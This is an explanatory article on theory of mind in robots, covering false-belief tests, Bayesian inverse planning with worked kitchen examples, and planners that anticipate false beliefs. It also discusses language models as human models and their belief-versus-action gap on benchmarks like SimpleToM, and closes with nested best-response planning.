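# Theory of mind in robots: planning a best response to a modelled human perspective

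## What does it mean for a robot to have a theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to another agent and to predict that agent's behaviour from them. Psychologists first studied it in apes and children. Roboticists borrowed the idea for machines that work beside people, because a machine that tracks only where things are will often misread what a person is doing. A robot with a theory of mind models how the person sees the situation, uses that model to predict what the person will do, and chooses its own action based on the prediction.

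Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, tested this with a humanoid robot, Leonardo, whose job was to help a person get food. The person watched an experimenter put cookies in box A and chips in box B, then left the room, and the experimenter swapped the contents. When the person came back, they started on the combination lock of box A. They wanted cookies and believed the cookies were still there, but a helper who considered only the boxes' current contents would conclude that they wanted chips. Leonardo could not hand things over, but it had a remote control for two small boxes of spare snacks, and it opened the one with cookies. Without the remote control, it pointed to box B, where the cookies now were.

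Leonardo managed this by keeping two sets of records about the objects in the room, one for itself and one for the person. The same software maintained both, and only the input differed. The robot added an observation to the person's set if the object lay inside the person's cone of vision, calculated from their position and orientation, and no obstacle the robot could detect blocked the view. The person did not see the swap, so their set still placed the cookies in box A. When the person reached for the lock, the robot used their set to work out that they wanted the cookies, then used its own set, which placed the cookies in box B, to plan how to help.

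The task can be difficult even for people. When Breazeal and colleagues put 20 people in the robot's place, 14 offered the right snack after the swap and three offered the wrong one. Leonardo chose correctly, but it had advantages that a robot in a home would lack. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the people and objects, and the robot had only a short list of possible human goals to consider.

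### From chimpanzees to children

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on chimpanzees, defining it as imputing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They left aside whether her theory was accurate or complete, which they considered too difficult to test for the moment. By their definition, a robot that attributes a belief to a person has a theory of mind, even if the person does not hold that belief.

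Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that Sarah's success had more than one explanation. She might have picked what she herself would do in the actor's place, without any idea of what the actor knew. When a person's beliefs are true, predicting their action from those beliefs gives the same result as predicting it from the facts. The standard test therefore uses a false belief, as Bloom and German (2000) explain, so that a correct answer shows an understanding that the person's mental state, and not the state of the world, causes the action.

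Wimmer and Perner published that test in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place and leave, and then saw the object move to another place while the character was away. They had to point to where the character would look on returning. According to the study's abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of 4–6-year-olds and 86% of 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since the 4–6-year-olds had lost track of where the object started in only about 20% of their errors.

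A failure is harder to interpret, because the child also has to follow two characters and remember two locations, which Bloom and German count as difficulties in their own right. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) point to experiments that record where children look instead of asking them a question. These experiments suggest the ability could be present well before the age of four. A robot's pass, by contrast, is weak evidence of any wider skill, because a designer who knows the test can build exactly the mechanism needed to pass it.

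### How the idea entered robotics

Most roboticists trace the idea to *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (Scassellati, 2002). The paper examines two psychological accounts of how children come to understand minds, Leslie's and Baron-Cohen's, and what each would require of a machine. In Baron-Cohen's account, the child first detects goals in self-propelled movement and detects where eyes point, then uses these abilities to build shared attention, and finally becomes able to represent beliefs, including false ones. Scassellati worked on the early steps, such as finding faces and eyes and telling animate from inanimate motion, on Cog, an upper-torso humanoid at MIT, but attributing beliefs remained a plan.

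Researchers next turned to perspective-taking. *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots* (Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues, 2005) begins with astronauts at work. Schultz (2007), a member of that team, reports in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction* that in about 4,000 utterances from training for a space-station assembly task, speakers changed their frame of reference roughly every other utterance. About a quarter of the time, they had to adopt someone else's perspective or make the other person adopt theirs. Schultz's example for robots is an astronaut who says "Pass me the wrench" when the robot can see two wrenches and the astronaut can see only one. People in the robot's position pass the wrench they know the other person can see, and the team built a robot that could solve such problems.

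A year later Berlin, Gray and colleagues (2006), in *Perspective Taking*, applied the same idea to learning. A teacher put pegs into the holes of every block they could see. One blue block stayed empty because a barrier hid it from the teacher, but a simulated Leonardo could see it. The robot learned the rule "fill all but blue" when it used its own viewpoint, and the rule the teacher meant, "fill all", when it used the teacher's.

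These systems relied on object records and task knowledge supplied by their designers. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, summarizes later work that includes a model of the person in the robot's planning equations. Dragan argues that robots already plan with a theory of physics, and that robots among people need a theory of mind they can plan with in the same way. The robot treats the person as a second decision-maker whose aims it cannot see and has to estimate.

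Recent work still addresses the older question of who knows where things are. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that compares its own map of objects with its estimate of the person's map, and alerts the person to mismatches that matter for the task. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) intervenes only when a false belief stops the person from getting something done. Evaluation is less advanced. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies and found that none reported how many interactions succeeded and how many failed. Some researchers doubt the whole approach. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) proposes that robots learn to coordinate with people instead of inferring hidden states.

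### The decision theory, in a kitchen

A simple example can introduce the vocabulary of the mathematical approach. Ana keeps her coffee in the cupboard. She steps out to take a phone call, and her flatmate moves the coffee to a drawer while a household robot watches. Ana comes back, still on the phone. Should the robot tell her where the coffee is?

A **reward function** gives each outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it. Suppose the robot gets 3 points for telling Ana something she needs to know, loses 4 for interrupting her call with something she already knows, and gets 0 for keeping quiet. Ana also has a reward function, which ranks coffee now above coffee after a search, but nobody has written it down. Dragan thinks a helpful robot should treat even its own reward function as uncertain, because it should pursue whatever the person wants, and people are very bad at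 specifying that.

A **Markov decision process** is a standard way to describe a problem in which an agent makes a series of choices over time. It lists the states the world can be in (Ana at the door, coffee in the drawer), the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so earlier history can be ignored. A **policy** is a rule for which action to take in each state, for instance "if Ana opens the cupboard and the coffee is in the drawer, speak". Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

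The robot cannot observe what Ana thinks, but it can hold a **belief** about it in the technical sense, which is a probability distribution over the possibilities. Ana may have glimpsed the move through the doorway, so the robot gives probability 0.5 to "Ana thinks the coffee is in the cupboard" and 0.5 to "Ana knows it is in the drawer". Speaking then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, so silence is better.

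Then Ana walks to the cupboard, and the robot revises its belief using **Bayes' rule**. It multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

new belief(*h*) ∝ old belief(*h*) × P(observation | *h*)

Someone who thinks the coffee is in the cupboard might walk there with probability 0.9, and someone who knows it isn't might do so with probability 0.2, perhaps to get a cup. Multiplying these by the robot's prior probability of 0.5 for each belief gives 0.45 and 0.10, which rescale to about 0.82 and 0.18. The expected value of speaking is now about 0.82 × 3 − 0.18 × 4, or 1.7 points, so the robot should speak.

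The 0.9 and the 0.2 come from the robot's **human model**, its working description of how a person perceives, believes, wants and chooses. In Dragan's models, the probability that a person takes an action rises exponentially with the reward it brings them. Other methods of inferring a belief use different assumptions.

A **best response** is the policy that earns an agent the most reward, given how the other agent will behave. The robot's best response is to speak if Ana is about to search the cupboard and to stay silent if she is on her way to the drawer. Ana also reacts to the robot, so a robot that plans several moves ahead has to work out her response to each action it might take, which nests one planning problem inside another.

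So far the robot has used only **first-order** theory of mind, which models what Ana believes about the world. **Second-order** theory of mind models what Ana believes about the robot's own beliefs or goals. Suppose the robot rolls over to the drawer as a silent hint. Ana will look inside if she thinks the robot is trying to show her something, but will ignore it if she thinks it is tidying up. A robot without a second-order model cannot predict which she will do. Premack and Woodruff noticed that such attributions can be nested, as in "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", and put the human limit at about four steps.

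### Wrong about the person, or unable to be right

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the robot has understood Ana. Her **actual perspective** is what she really sees, believes and wants. The robot has no access to it, so it plans around an **assumed perspective**, which is how its human model represents what she sees, believes and wants. Before the robot entered the kitchen, its designers had also chosen which perspectives it could consider, and in this example they allowed two. In one of Dragan's driving projects, the researchers sorted drivers into a handful of styles and had the car estimate which style of driver it was facing.

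Suppose Ana did see the coffee move, and went to the cupboard for a cup. The robot has then given 82% probability to the wrong possibility, but it also considers the right one, so further evidence can correct its estimate. Ana takes a cup and turns towards the drawer. If someone who knows where the coffee is would do this with probability 0.8, and someone who does not know would do it with probability 0.05, the robot's probability that she is mistaken drops from 82% to 22%.

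Now suppose that Ana wants tea, which has been in the cupboard all along. Neither entry on the list describes her. She goes to the cupboard for the tea, and again for the sugar, and the robot counts each trip as more evidence that she is looking for coffee. After the second trip it is about 95% sure. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the possibilities it starts with, so an option that the designers left out can never gain any. Adjusting the 0.5, the 0.9 or the 0.2 would not help, because no value of these numbers represents wanting tea. A human model is **misspecified** when no setting of its adjustable numbers makes it match the real person.

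Real systems have this problem, including successful ones. The robot of Berlin and colleagues chose the same rule as the largest group of human learners on every task. But on the task with the hidden blue block, 13 of the 20 people who learned from a live teacher followed rules that fitted neither "fill all" nor "all but blue". Participants often used rules about number or spatial arrangement, which the robot could not represent and so could not have learned from a teacher, no matter how many demonstrations it saw. Leonardo's cone of vision has a similar gap. Someone in the corridor who heard about the swap would know where the cookies were, but no position or angle of the cone would make the robot record that knowledge.

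A robot's model of a person can be wrong and still be useful. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles together with a robot. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the jointly optimal plan, which people inevitably fail to do. When the robot kept to its original plan whatever the person did, the person had to adapt. When it made the same false assumption but recalculated after each target the person reached, the teams finished significantly faster. Teams did better still with a third version, which used Bayes' rule to predict the person's next target before they reached it.

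## How can a robot work out what a person believes?

A robot can estimate a person's beliefs by working forwards from what the person could see, as Leonardo did with its cone of vision, or backwards from what the person does. If someone tugs at the lock of an empty box, they probably think something is inside. Working backwards is harder because actions depend on what people want as well as what they believe, and the robot can observe neither. The robot in Ana's kitchen, for example, inferred that she wanted coffee when she wanted tea.

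**Bayesian inverse planning** works backwards from a person's actions to estimate, together, the beliefs and goals that would have led to them. Roboticists have adapted a version called the Bayesian theory of mind, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2011. According to *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023), it was the first model to infer beliefs, desires and perceptions jointly from behaviour. It assumes that people build a picture of the world from what is in their line of sight and what they already knew, then do whatever should get them what they want if that picture is right.

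### From an action to a belief

The method has four steps:

1. List every combination of belief and goal that the person might have, and give each a starting probability.
2. For each combination, work out how likely someone with that belief and that goal would be to take each available action.
3. Watch what the person does.
4. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination.

In symbols, with *b* for a belief, *g* for a goal and *a* for the action:

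P(*b*, *g* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *b*, *g*) × P(*b*, *g*)

The term P(*a* | *b*, *g*) is called the likelihood. To calculate it, the robot has to solve a planning problem from the person's point of view. A common choice is the exponential rule that Dragan uses:

P(*a* | *b*, *g*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*a*, *b*, *g*))

Here *Q* is the reward the person would expect from the action, given their belief and goal, and β sets how reliably they pick the better option. The rule uses the reward they expect, which may differ from the one they get. Walking to a cupboard that has no coffee in it is a good move for someone who thinks the coffee is there, so the model can explain the mistake without treating the person as irrational. (People also make choices that no belief would justify, which is a separate problem.)

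In Ana's kitchen, the coffee is now in the drawer, and the robot does not know whether Ana noticed the move. This time it also considers that she might want tea, which is in the cupboard. It gives each of the four combinations of drink and belief a starting probability of 25%. If β is 1, and someone who expects to find their drink in the cupboard values going there 2.2 points more than going to the drawer, they will choose the cupboard with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2.2), or about 0.9. Someone who wants coffee and knows it is in the drawer might still go to the cupboard with probability 0.2, perhaps for a cup.

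Ana walks to the cupboard, opens it, and starts searching behind the tea.

| Ana wants | She thinks the coffee is in | Start | Chance of walking to the cupboard | After the walk | Chance of searching behind the tea | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | the cupboard | 25% | 0.9 | 31% | 0.8 | 87% |
| coffee | the drawer | 25% | 0.2 | 7% | 0.1 | 2% |
| tea | the cupboard | 25% | 0.9 | 31% | 0.05 | 5% |
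| tea | the drawer | 25% | 0.9 | 31% | 0.05 | 5% |

Ana needs help only if she wants coffee and thinks it is in the cupboard. After she walks to the cupboard, the probability of this is 31%. With the same rewards as before (3 points for useful news, minus 4 for a needless interruption), speaking has an expected value of about −1.8 points, so the robot keeps quiet. When coffee was the only goal it considered, the robot spoke at this point. Ana then searches the cupboard and leaves the tea, which she would have taken if she wanted it. The probability that she wants coffee and is looking in the wrong place rises to 87%, the expected value of speaking rises to about 2.1 points, and the robot tells her to try the drawer.

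Ana's beliefs also change while she searches, so the robot has to update its picture of them. It does this by applying Bayes' rule a second time, from her position:

Ana's new belief(*y*) ∝ P(*o* | *x*, *y*) × Ana's old belief(*y*)

In this formula, *y* is a place where the coffee might be, *x* is where Ana is standing, and *o* is what she sees from there. The full model has another term for how she and the objects may have moved since the last step. Suppose she was 90% sure the coffee was in the cupboard rather than the drawer, and would overlook a jar in the cupboard one time in ten. If she looks there and finds nothing, the cupboard's weight becomes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the drawer's becomes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so her confidence in the cupboard drops to about 47%. A robot that skipped this step would expect her to keep searching the cupboard.

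Baker's model repeats both updates as the person moves. It can also use later actions to reinterpret earlier ones. For instance, when Ana searches behind the tea, a different reason for her walk across the kitchen becomes the most likely one.

The arithmetic is easy with four combinations, but ten objects that could each be in any of ten places have ten billion possible arrangements, and a person could believe any one of them. Designers therefore limit how many possibilities the robot considers.

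### Robots that track false beliefs

Hellou and colleagues applied the model to a game from a 2009 experiment with 18-month-old infants. One person, the searcher, puts a toy in one of two boxes. Another, the tricker, may then move it to the other box, either in front of the searcher or while the searcher is out of the room. The searcher then walks to a box. The simulated searchers went to the box where they thought the toy was if they wanted it, and to the other box if they didn't.

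The team generated 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to the boxes, and varied how often the searcher missed the swap and how often they wanted the toy. The model's estimates of belief followed these settings closely. When searchers held a false belief half the time, it inferred one about half the time. Its estimates of desire were also good when the searcher was at a box. But when the team counted every moment of the game, the model inferred an interest in the toy at most about 40% of the time, compared with a true figure of 50%. The team attributes this to the lack of evidence about what searchers want when they are away from the boxes. These results compare overall rates, so they do not show how often the model was right about a particular visit.

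The team then staged the game with two actors and Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper recognised their faces to tell the searcher from the tricker, and used a neural network to count the people in view and work out whether the searcher was there for the swap. The searcher ended up next to the original box in both versions of the scene. When they had missed the swap, the robot inferred that they wanted the ball and pointed to the box that now held it. When they had watched the swap, it inferred that they were not interested in the ball and told them so. The robot drew opposite conclusions from the same final action because it took the searcher's belief into account.

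The conclusion about the searcher who watched the swap may be wrong, because it depends on the rule that people who don't want the toy go to the box where it isn't. A real person might go back to the first box because they had stopped paying attention or wanted to check that it was empty, and the robot would interpret either as a lack of interest. The demonstration shows that the software runs on a robot with ordinary cameras, but not that the model matches how people behave in the game, which the team says user studies should test.

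The next project by Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (2025), did involve participants. It extended the model to a task with several steps, in which a simulated robot tidies away a ball and a teddy bear. To keep the computation manageable, they used hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a task into smaller ones (collect a toy, deliver a toy) and reuses the solutions. The robot infers the person's beliefs and preferences from their instructions, and doesn't assume that they believe whatever it tells them. In one example, a user asks for the ball, and the robot finds the bear in its place and reports the swap. If the user then sends the robot to the other location, it infers that they now know where the ball is. If the user ignores the report and tells the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, it infers that they still expect a ball, until they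 see the robot carrying the bear.

The team recruited 164 people online and analysed the answers of 110, after removing those who did not finish, failed an attention check or did not meet the entry conditions. Participants first learned where the toys were in a virtual room. The experimenters then covered the room in fog and swapped the toys, and the robot asked which one it should pick up first. Each participant met one of four robots:

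- The robot that used beliefs and desires went where the participant sent it, said that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked whether to take this one or try the other place.
- The robot that used only beliefs reported the swap and picked up the toy without asking.
- The robot that used only desires went where the participant sent it, picked up whatever was there, and said that it was following their suggestion.
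- The robot that used neither went to the other location and said that it was picking up the object.

Participants rated how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it met their expectations, and the team combined these ratings into a transparency score. The two robots that used beliefs scored significantly higher than the two that did not. They also scored higher for helping participants understand what had changed in the room. The robot that used both beliefs and desires scored significantly higher for perceived theory of mind than the desires-only robot and the robot that used neither, but not significantly higher than the beliefs-only robot. The team had predicted that participants would trust the most transparent robot most, but the beliefs-only robot received the highest trust ratings, and it differed significantly only from the robot that used neither.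 No other differences in trust were significant.

It is hard to tell how much the inference contributed to these results. The two robots with the higher transparency scores were also the only two that told participants about the swap, in sentences the team had written in advance. A robot that announced every misplaced toy, without modelling the participant, could have given the same message as the beliefs-only robot. The study is good evidence that people like to be told when they are mistaken about something. To show that a robot needs a theory of mind to do this, an experiment would have to include cases where the person already knows, so that a robot without a model would interrupt them unnecessarily.

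### Preventing a false belief before it arises

The robots described so far notice false beliefs after they form. But a robot can also cause a false belief just by doing something useful while the person is out of the room. *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, by Favier, Shekhar and Alami, describes a planner that looks ahead for these cases.

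In the main example, a person and a robot are cooking pasta. The robot has to turn on the stove and clean the counter, the person has to fetch the pasta from another room and pour it in, and either of them can salt the water. If the robot does its jobs and salts the water while the person is away, the person will come back and see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so they may add more salt.

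The planner works out what a person believes from what they could have seen. Its designers mark each fact as either observable, like the stove being on, or inferable, like there being salt in the water. A person learns an observable fact by being in the same place as the thing it concerns, and an inferable fact only by doing the action that causes it or being there when someone else does it. With these rules, the planner can simulate the person's beliefs at every point in a possible plan before anyone acts.

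A false belief does not always matter, so the planner compares what the person would do next given their own beliefs with what they would do given the robot's. If the possible actions or their effects differ, the false belief is relevant. In the pasta example, a person who doesn't know about the salt might add it again, whereas one who knows would pour in the pasta, so the robot has to act. If the robot cleans the counter while the person is away, they will be wrong about that too, but it doesn't affect their part in the cooking, so the robot doesn't correct them.

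The planner can deal with a relevant false belief in two ways. It can have the robot tell the person the smallest set of facts that leaves them with no relevant false beliefs. To find this set, it tries correcting one belief at a time, then larger combinations. If the false belief would come from a single action that the person misses, the planner also considers having the robot delay that action until the person can watch. For example, the robot can hold the salt until the person is back, so it doesn't need to tell them anything.

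The team tested the planner on 1,536 generated problems in three settings: cooking pasta, packing boxes and servicing a car. The person and the robot differed on at least one belief in more than 87.5% of them. When the robot could only talk, 72.6% of its plans included a message, compared with 68.1% when it could also delay actions. The new planner found a valid plan for every problem. The older planner it extends solved 18.7% of all the problems and only 7.1% of those in which the person started with a false belief, although it was not designed to handle such differences without special modelling.

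No people took part, so these figures describe how the planner behaves under its own assumptions, some of which are strong. The simulated person notices everything observable in the room they are in. They also either know the truth or hold a definite false belief, so the planner cannot represent someone who suspects that the water is already salted and decides to taste it. Baker's model can represent that doubt because it describes beliefs as probabilities. But inverse planning has to wait until the person does something that reveals their belief, and by then they may already have added salt a second time.

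### Language models as the human model

In all these systems, designers write down in advance what people might believe and want, and how they would act. Language models can spare them some of this work. The models have learned from a vast amount of text about people, so a robot can describe a situation to a model and ask what a person would do.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model inside the Bayesian calculation. In its task, taken from the board game La Boca, a person and a robot arm take turns placing nine coloured pieces on a small grid to build a structure that must look right from both sides. Each has a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's picture. The robot keeps a probability for each picture the person might have,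 and updates it with Bayes' rule after the person acts or speaks. The likelihood is difficult to calculate because the usual method may require solving a separate building problem for each candidate picture. The system approximates it with a language model in two stages. It first gives the model the current structure and one candidate picture, and asks what someone with that picture would plausibly do. It then asks the model to compare these predictions with what the person did, and uses the resulting compatibility value as the likelihood. If the values were 0.6 for one picture and 0.2 for each of three others, and all four were equally likely before, the first picture's probability would rise from 25% to 50%.

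The language model also plans the robot's moves, and ordinary software checks that each move is physically possible, for instance that no piece hangs in mid-air. The team chose GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, for its speed and low cost.

Five graduate students tried the system in a pilot study. They took 5.2 steps on average with the full system and 6.4 when the robot used the same language model without estimating the person's picture. Everyone completed the task in both cases. The students also worked with a robot that used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which two copies of the software had practised with each other. Only one student finished with that robot, and the other four gave up in frustration. Average trust scores were 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after working with the full system, 81.1 without the estimate, and 57.1 with the reinforcement-learning policy.

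The average probability of the correct picture rose at each update, so the inference seems to work with four candidates. How much it helps is less clear, because adding it made a difference of 1.2 steps among five people, and the robot achieved most of its improvement over reinforcement learning without it. The language model's compatibility values also may not behave like real probabilities, and Mangalindan and colleagues list better-calibrated estimates as future work. In this task, the robot has to infer the person's goal, but both partners can always see the whole structure, so it never has to detect a false belief about the structure.

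Language models used to do much worse in a test of this kind. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked whether a robot could use GPT-4 in place of a human observer. In one of their 20 situations, a robot picks up a block that it must take either left or right, then steps left, and GPT-4 has to judge whether someone watching could tell where the robot is going. GPT-4's answers were statistically similar to those of 100 human participants, who also tended to agree with its explanations.

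The team then added one sentence to each description: "The human observer can not see the robot acting in the environment." They also added "can't say" to the options. This was now the right answer, but GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. When 20 people watched a video in which the robot was too blurred to see, 75% chose "can't say" and the rest chose "no". GPT-4 also did worse when the description mentioned a label irrelevant to the answer. It switched between yes and no when the team asked it the same question ten times, but they had set its randomness to the maximum, so some switching was likely.

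These results come from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones. One result that has held up better comes from a version of GPT-4 that could process images. Given frames from the blurred video, it correctly answered that it could not see the robot acting, but still got the question about the observer wrong.

### Reporting a belief and using it

A robot needs a prediction of what the person will do, and a correct statement of what they believe is useful only if it leads to one. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test the two separately. In one of their 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is she aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she pays, was that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The 2026 version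 of the study covers 21 models, including these:

| Model | Is the person aware? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that Mary did not know about the mould, but in more than a third of the stories it still predicted that the character would act as if they knew. The scores far below 50% on the last question suggest a consistent error, since random guessing would do better. The models judge the action by the facts in the story instead of the facts available to the person. In Ana's kitchen, a model making this error would answer that she doesn't know the coffee has moved, then predict that she will go straight to the drawer.

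Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably fix this. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length about how dangerous the snake was and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that the neighbour did not know the snake was there.

Reminding a model of its own answer works better. Gu and colleagues asked models whether the person was aware, then included the question and answer in the next prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting actions, and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 82.8% at predicting actions, but only to 42.2% at judging them. This is encouraging for robots, because a designer can always program the software to query the model about the belief first and pass on the answer.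 The architecture of Mangalindan and colleagues similarly gives the planner an explicit estimate of the person's goal.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three open models of modest size to find out whether models lack the ability to use beliefs or have it but fail to apply it. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their actions only 28.9% of the time. (Gu and colleagues measured 88.1% and 38.5% for a model of the same name, so the exact size of the gap depends on the test procedure.) Much of the failure disappeared with help. A reminder raised correct predictions to 63.2%, and combining the reminder with adjusting a small number of the model's weights on a related practice question raised them to 69.7%.

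When Saxena and colleagues gave Llama a solved example, its score for predictions rose to 66.0%, but its score for judging whether the action was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. They also tested models on DynToM, a benchmark in which people's mental states change from scene to scene. Even when given tables listing those states, the best of the three models answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly. A robot that works with someone all day faces changing mental states more often than the kind of situation described in a two-sentence story. The gap also depends on the test, and it was never more than 8.5 percentage points on OpenToM, a set of longer stories.

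*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons why a model might state a person's belief but not use it when acting: the model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or its representation of the belief may not be connected to its choice of action. The success of reminders supports the second explanation. Models may apply what they have learned about beliefs only when a situation resembles a theory-of-mind test. Some also make the opposite error, applying false-belief reasoning to people whose beliefs are true. To settle the question, the paper proposes altering a model's internal representation of its partner's belief during a cooperative game and checking whether the model's moves change.

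Tests that require models to act give similar results. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text on a coordination task, with 200 trials each. Instructing the models to reason about a partner's beliefs at a particular depth did not reliably change what they did. Most failed to send coherent non-verbal signals, and when models did send them, their partners failed to act on them. *ToMAS* (2026) cites an experiment in which frontier models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on a hard set of household coordination tasks.

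A robot's success in changing someone's mind is weak evidence that it has understood what they think. A speaker can persuade by choosing arguments to suit what the listener believes and wants, and *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced a multi-step persuasion task, MindGames, to test for this ability. But a speaker can also persuade without modelling the listener, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes in its title.

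These results don't show how well the strongest models available at the end of 2026 would do. The newest frontier model in the SimpleToM results is GPT-5, and more capable ones have come out since. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues described the size of the gap between inferring beliefs and predicting actions in frontier models as an open question. Greater capability alone may not close the gap, since GPT-5 predicted people's actions less accurately than the older o1-preview. A designer who wants to use a newer model can measure its gap by asking it what a person believes and then, in a separate conversation, what that person will do.

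## How does a robot find its best response to the person it has modelled?

To find its best response, a robot has to predict how the person would react to each plan it might follow. Dragan writes this as one maximisation inside another. Let *u*ᵣ be the robot's plan, or sequence of actions, and *u*ₕ the person's plan. *R*ᵣ and *R*ₕ are the total rewards the robot and the person receive from the two plans together. "Argmax" means the option that maximises the quantity after it.

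robot's plan = argmax over *u*ᵣ of *R*ᵣ(*u*ᵣ, reaction to *u*ᵣ)

reaction to *u*ᵣ = argmax over *u*ₕ of *R*ₕ(*u*ᵣ, *u*ₕ)

The human model predicts how the person will react to the robot's plan. In this version, the person takes that plan as given and does whatever is best for themselves. A designer could use a different rule, such as the exponential one from the previous section, and the robot's part of the problem would stay the same.

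Finding the best response is a **nested optimisation**, because the robot has to solve the person's optimisation problem once for each of its own possible plans. With three possible actions at each step, the robot has to solve nine such problems to plan two steps ahead and 59,049 to plan ten. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) has each autonomous car consider its influence on only one human driver because the computation is so heavy.

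In Dragan's example of a robot handing someone a mug, the nesting lets the robot influence the person's grasp through its own choice of hold. The person has to put the mug on a shelf, but people tend to take an object in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip. For each way it could hold the mug, the robot predicts the person's most comfortable grasp. It then chooses the hold for which that grasp also works well at the shelf.

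### "I think that you think that I think"

People often try to work out a robot's unknown goal from its behaviour, though the person taking the mug does not. A robot that models these inferences can choose its actions based on what people will conclude from them, and a person who suspects this can give the robot's behaviour less weight.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) analysed games in which neither player knows what the other wants. He called player 1's belief about player 2's goals a first-order expectation. Player 1 also needs a second-order expectation, about what player 2 thinks player 1 wants, and a third-order expectation, about what player 2 thinks player 1 thinks player 2 wants. The sequence never ends, and Harsanyi called this an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations". Each level after the first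 is a probability distribution over the possible distributions one level down, so even the first few levels are hard to compute with.

A robot has to act at some point, so its designers cut the regress off. They have several ways to do it.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans in which each is a best response to the other, so the robot can look for one without deciding how many levels deep the person reasons. Harsanyi extended the idea to players who are unsure of each other's goals by imagining a lottery that assigns everyone's goals before the game starts. Each player sees only their own result, but they all know the odds. This is a strong assumption for a household robot, because its new owner and its designers have never agreed on how likely the robot is to have any particular goal.

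Dragan gives three reasons not to model a person as solving the whole game. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the robot and the person want different things, the game usually has many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. Third, people don't make everyday decisions by solving a whole game. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, add that a player cannot use an equilibrium to decide what to do once the other player has departed from it.

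The robot can assume that the person only follows, responding to its plan without trying to influence it, as in the two formulas above. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) makes this assumption about drivers. The assumption stops the regress almost immediately, but it leaves out anyone who hesitates, bluffs or holds out so that the robot will give way.

One method uses a fixed number of levels of reasoning. The designer starts with a simple "level-0" agent that does not reason about anyone else, works out the best response to it, then the best response to that response, and stops after a few rounds. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) applies this method to a person and a robot who control the same system. The level-0 person plans as if the robot contributed nothing, and the level-1 robot plays its best response to that person.

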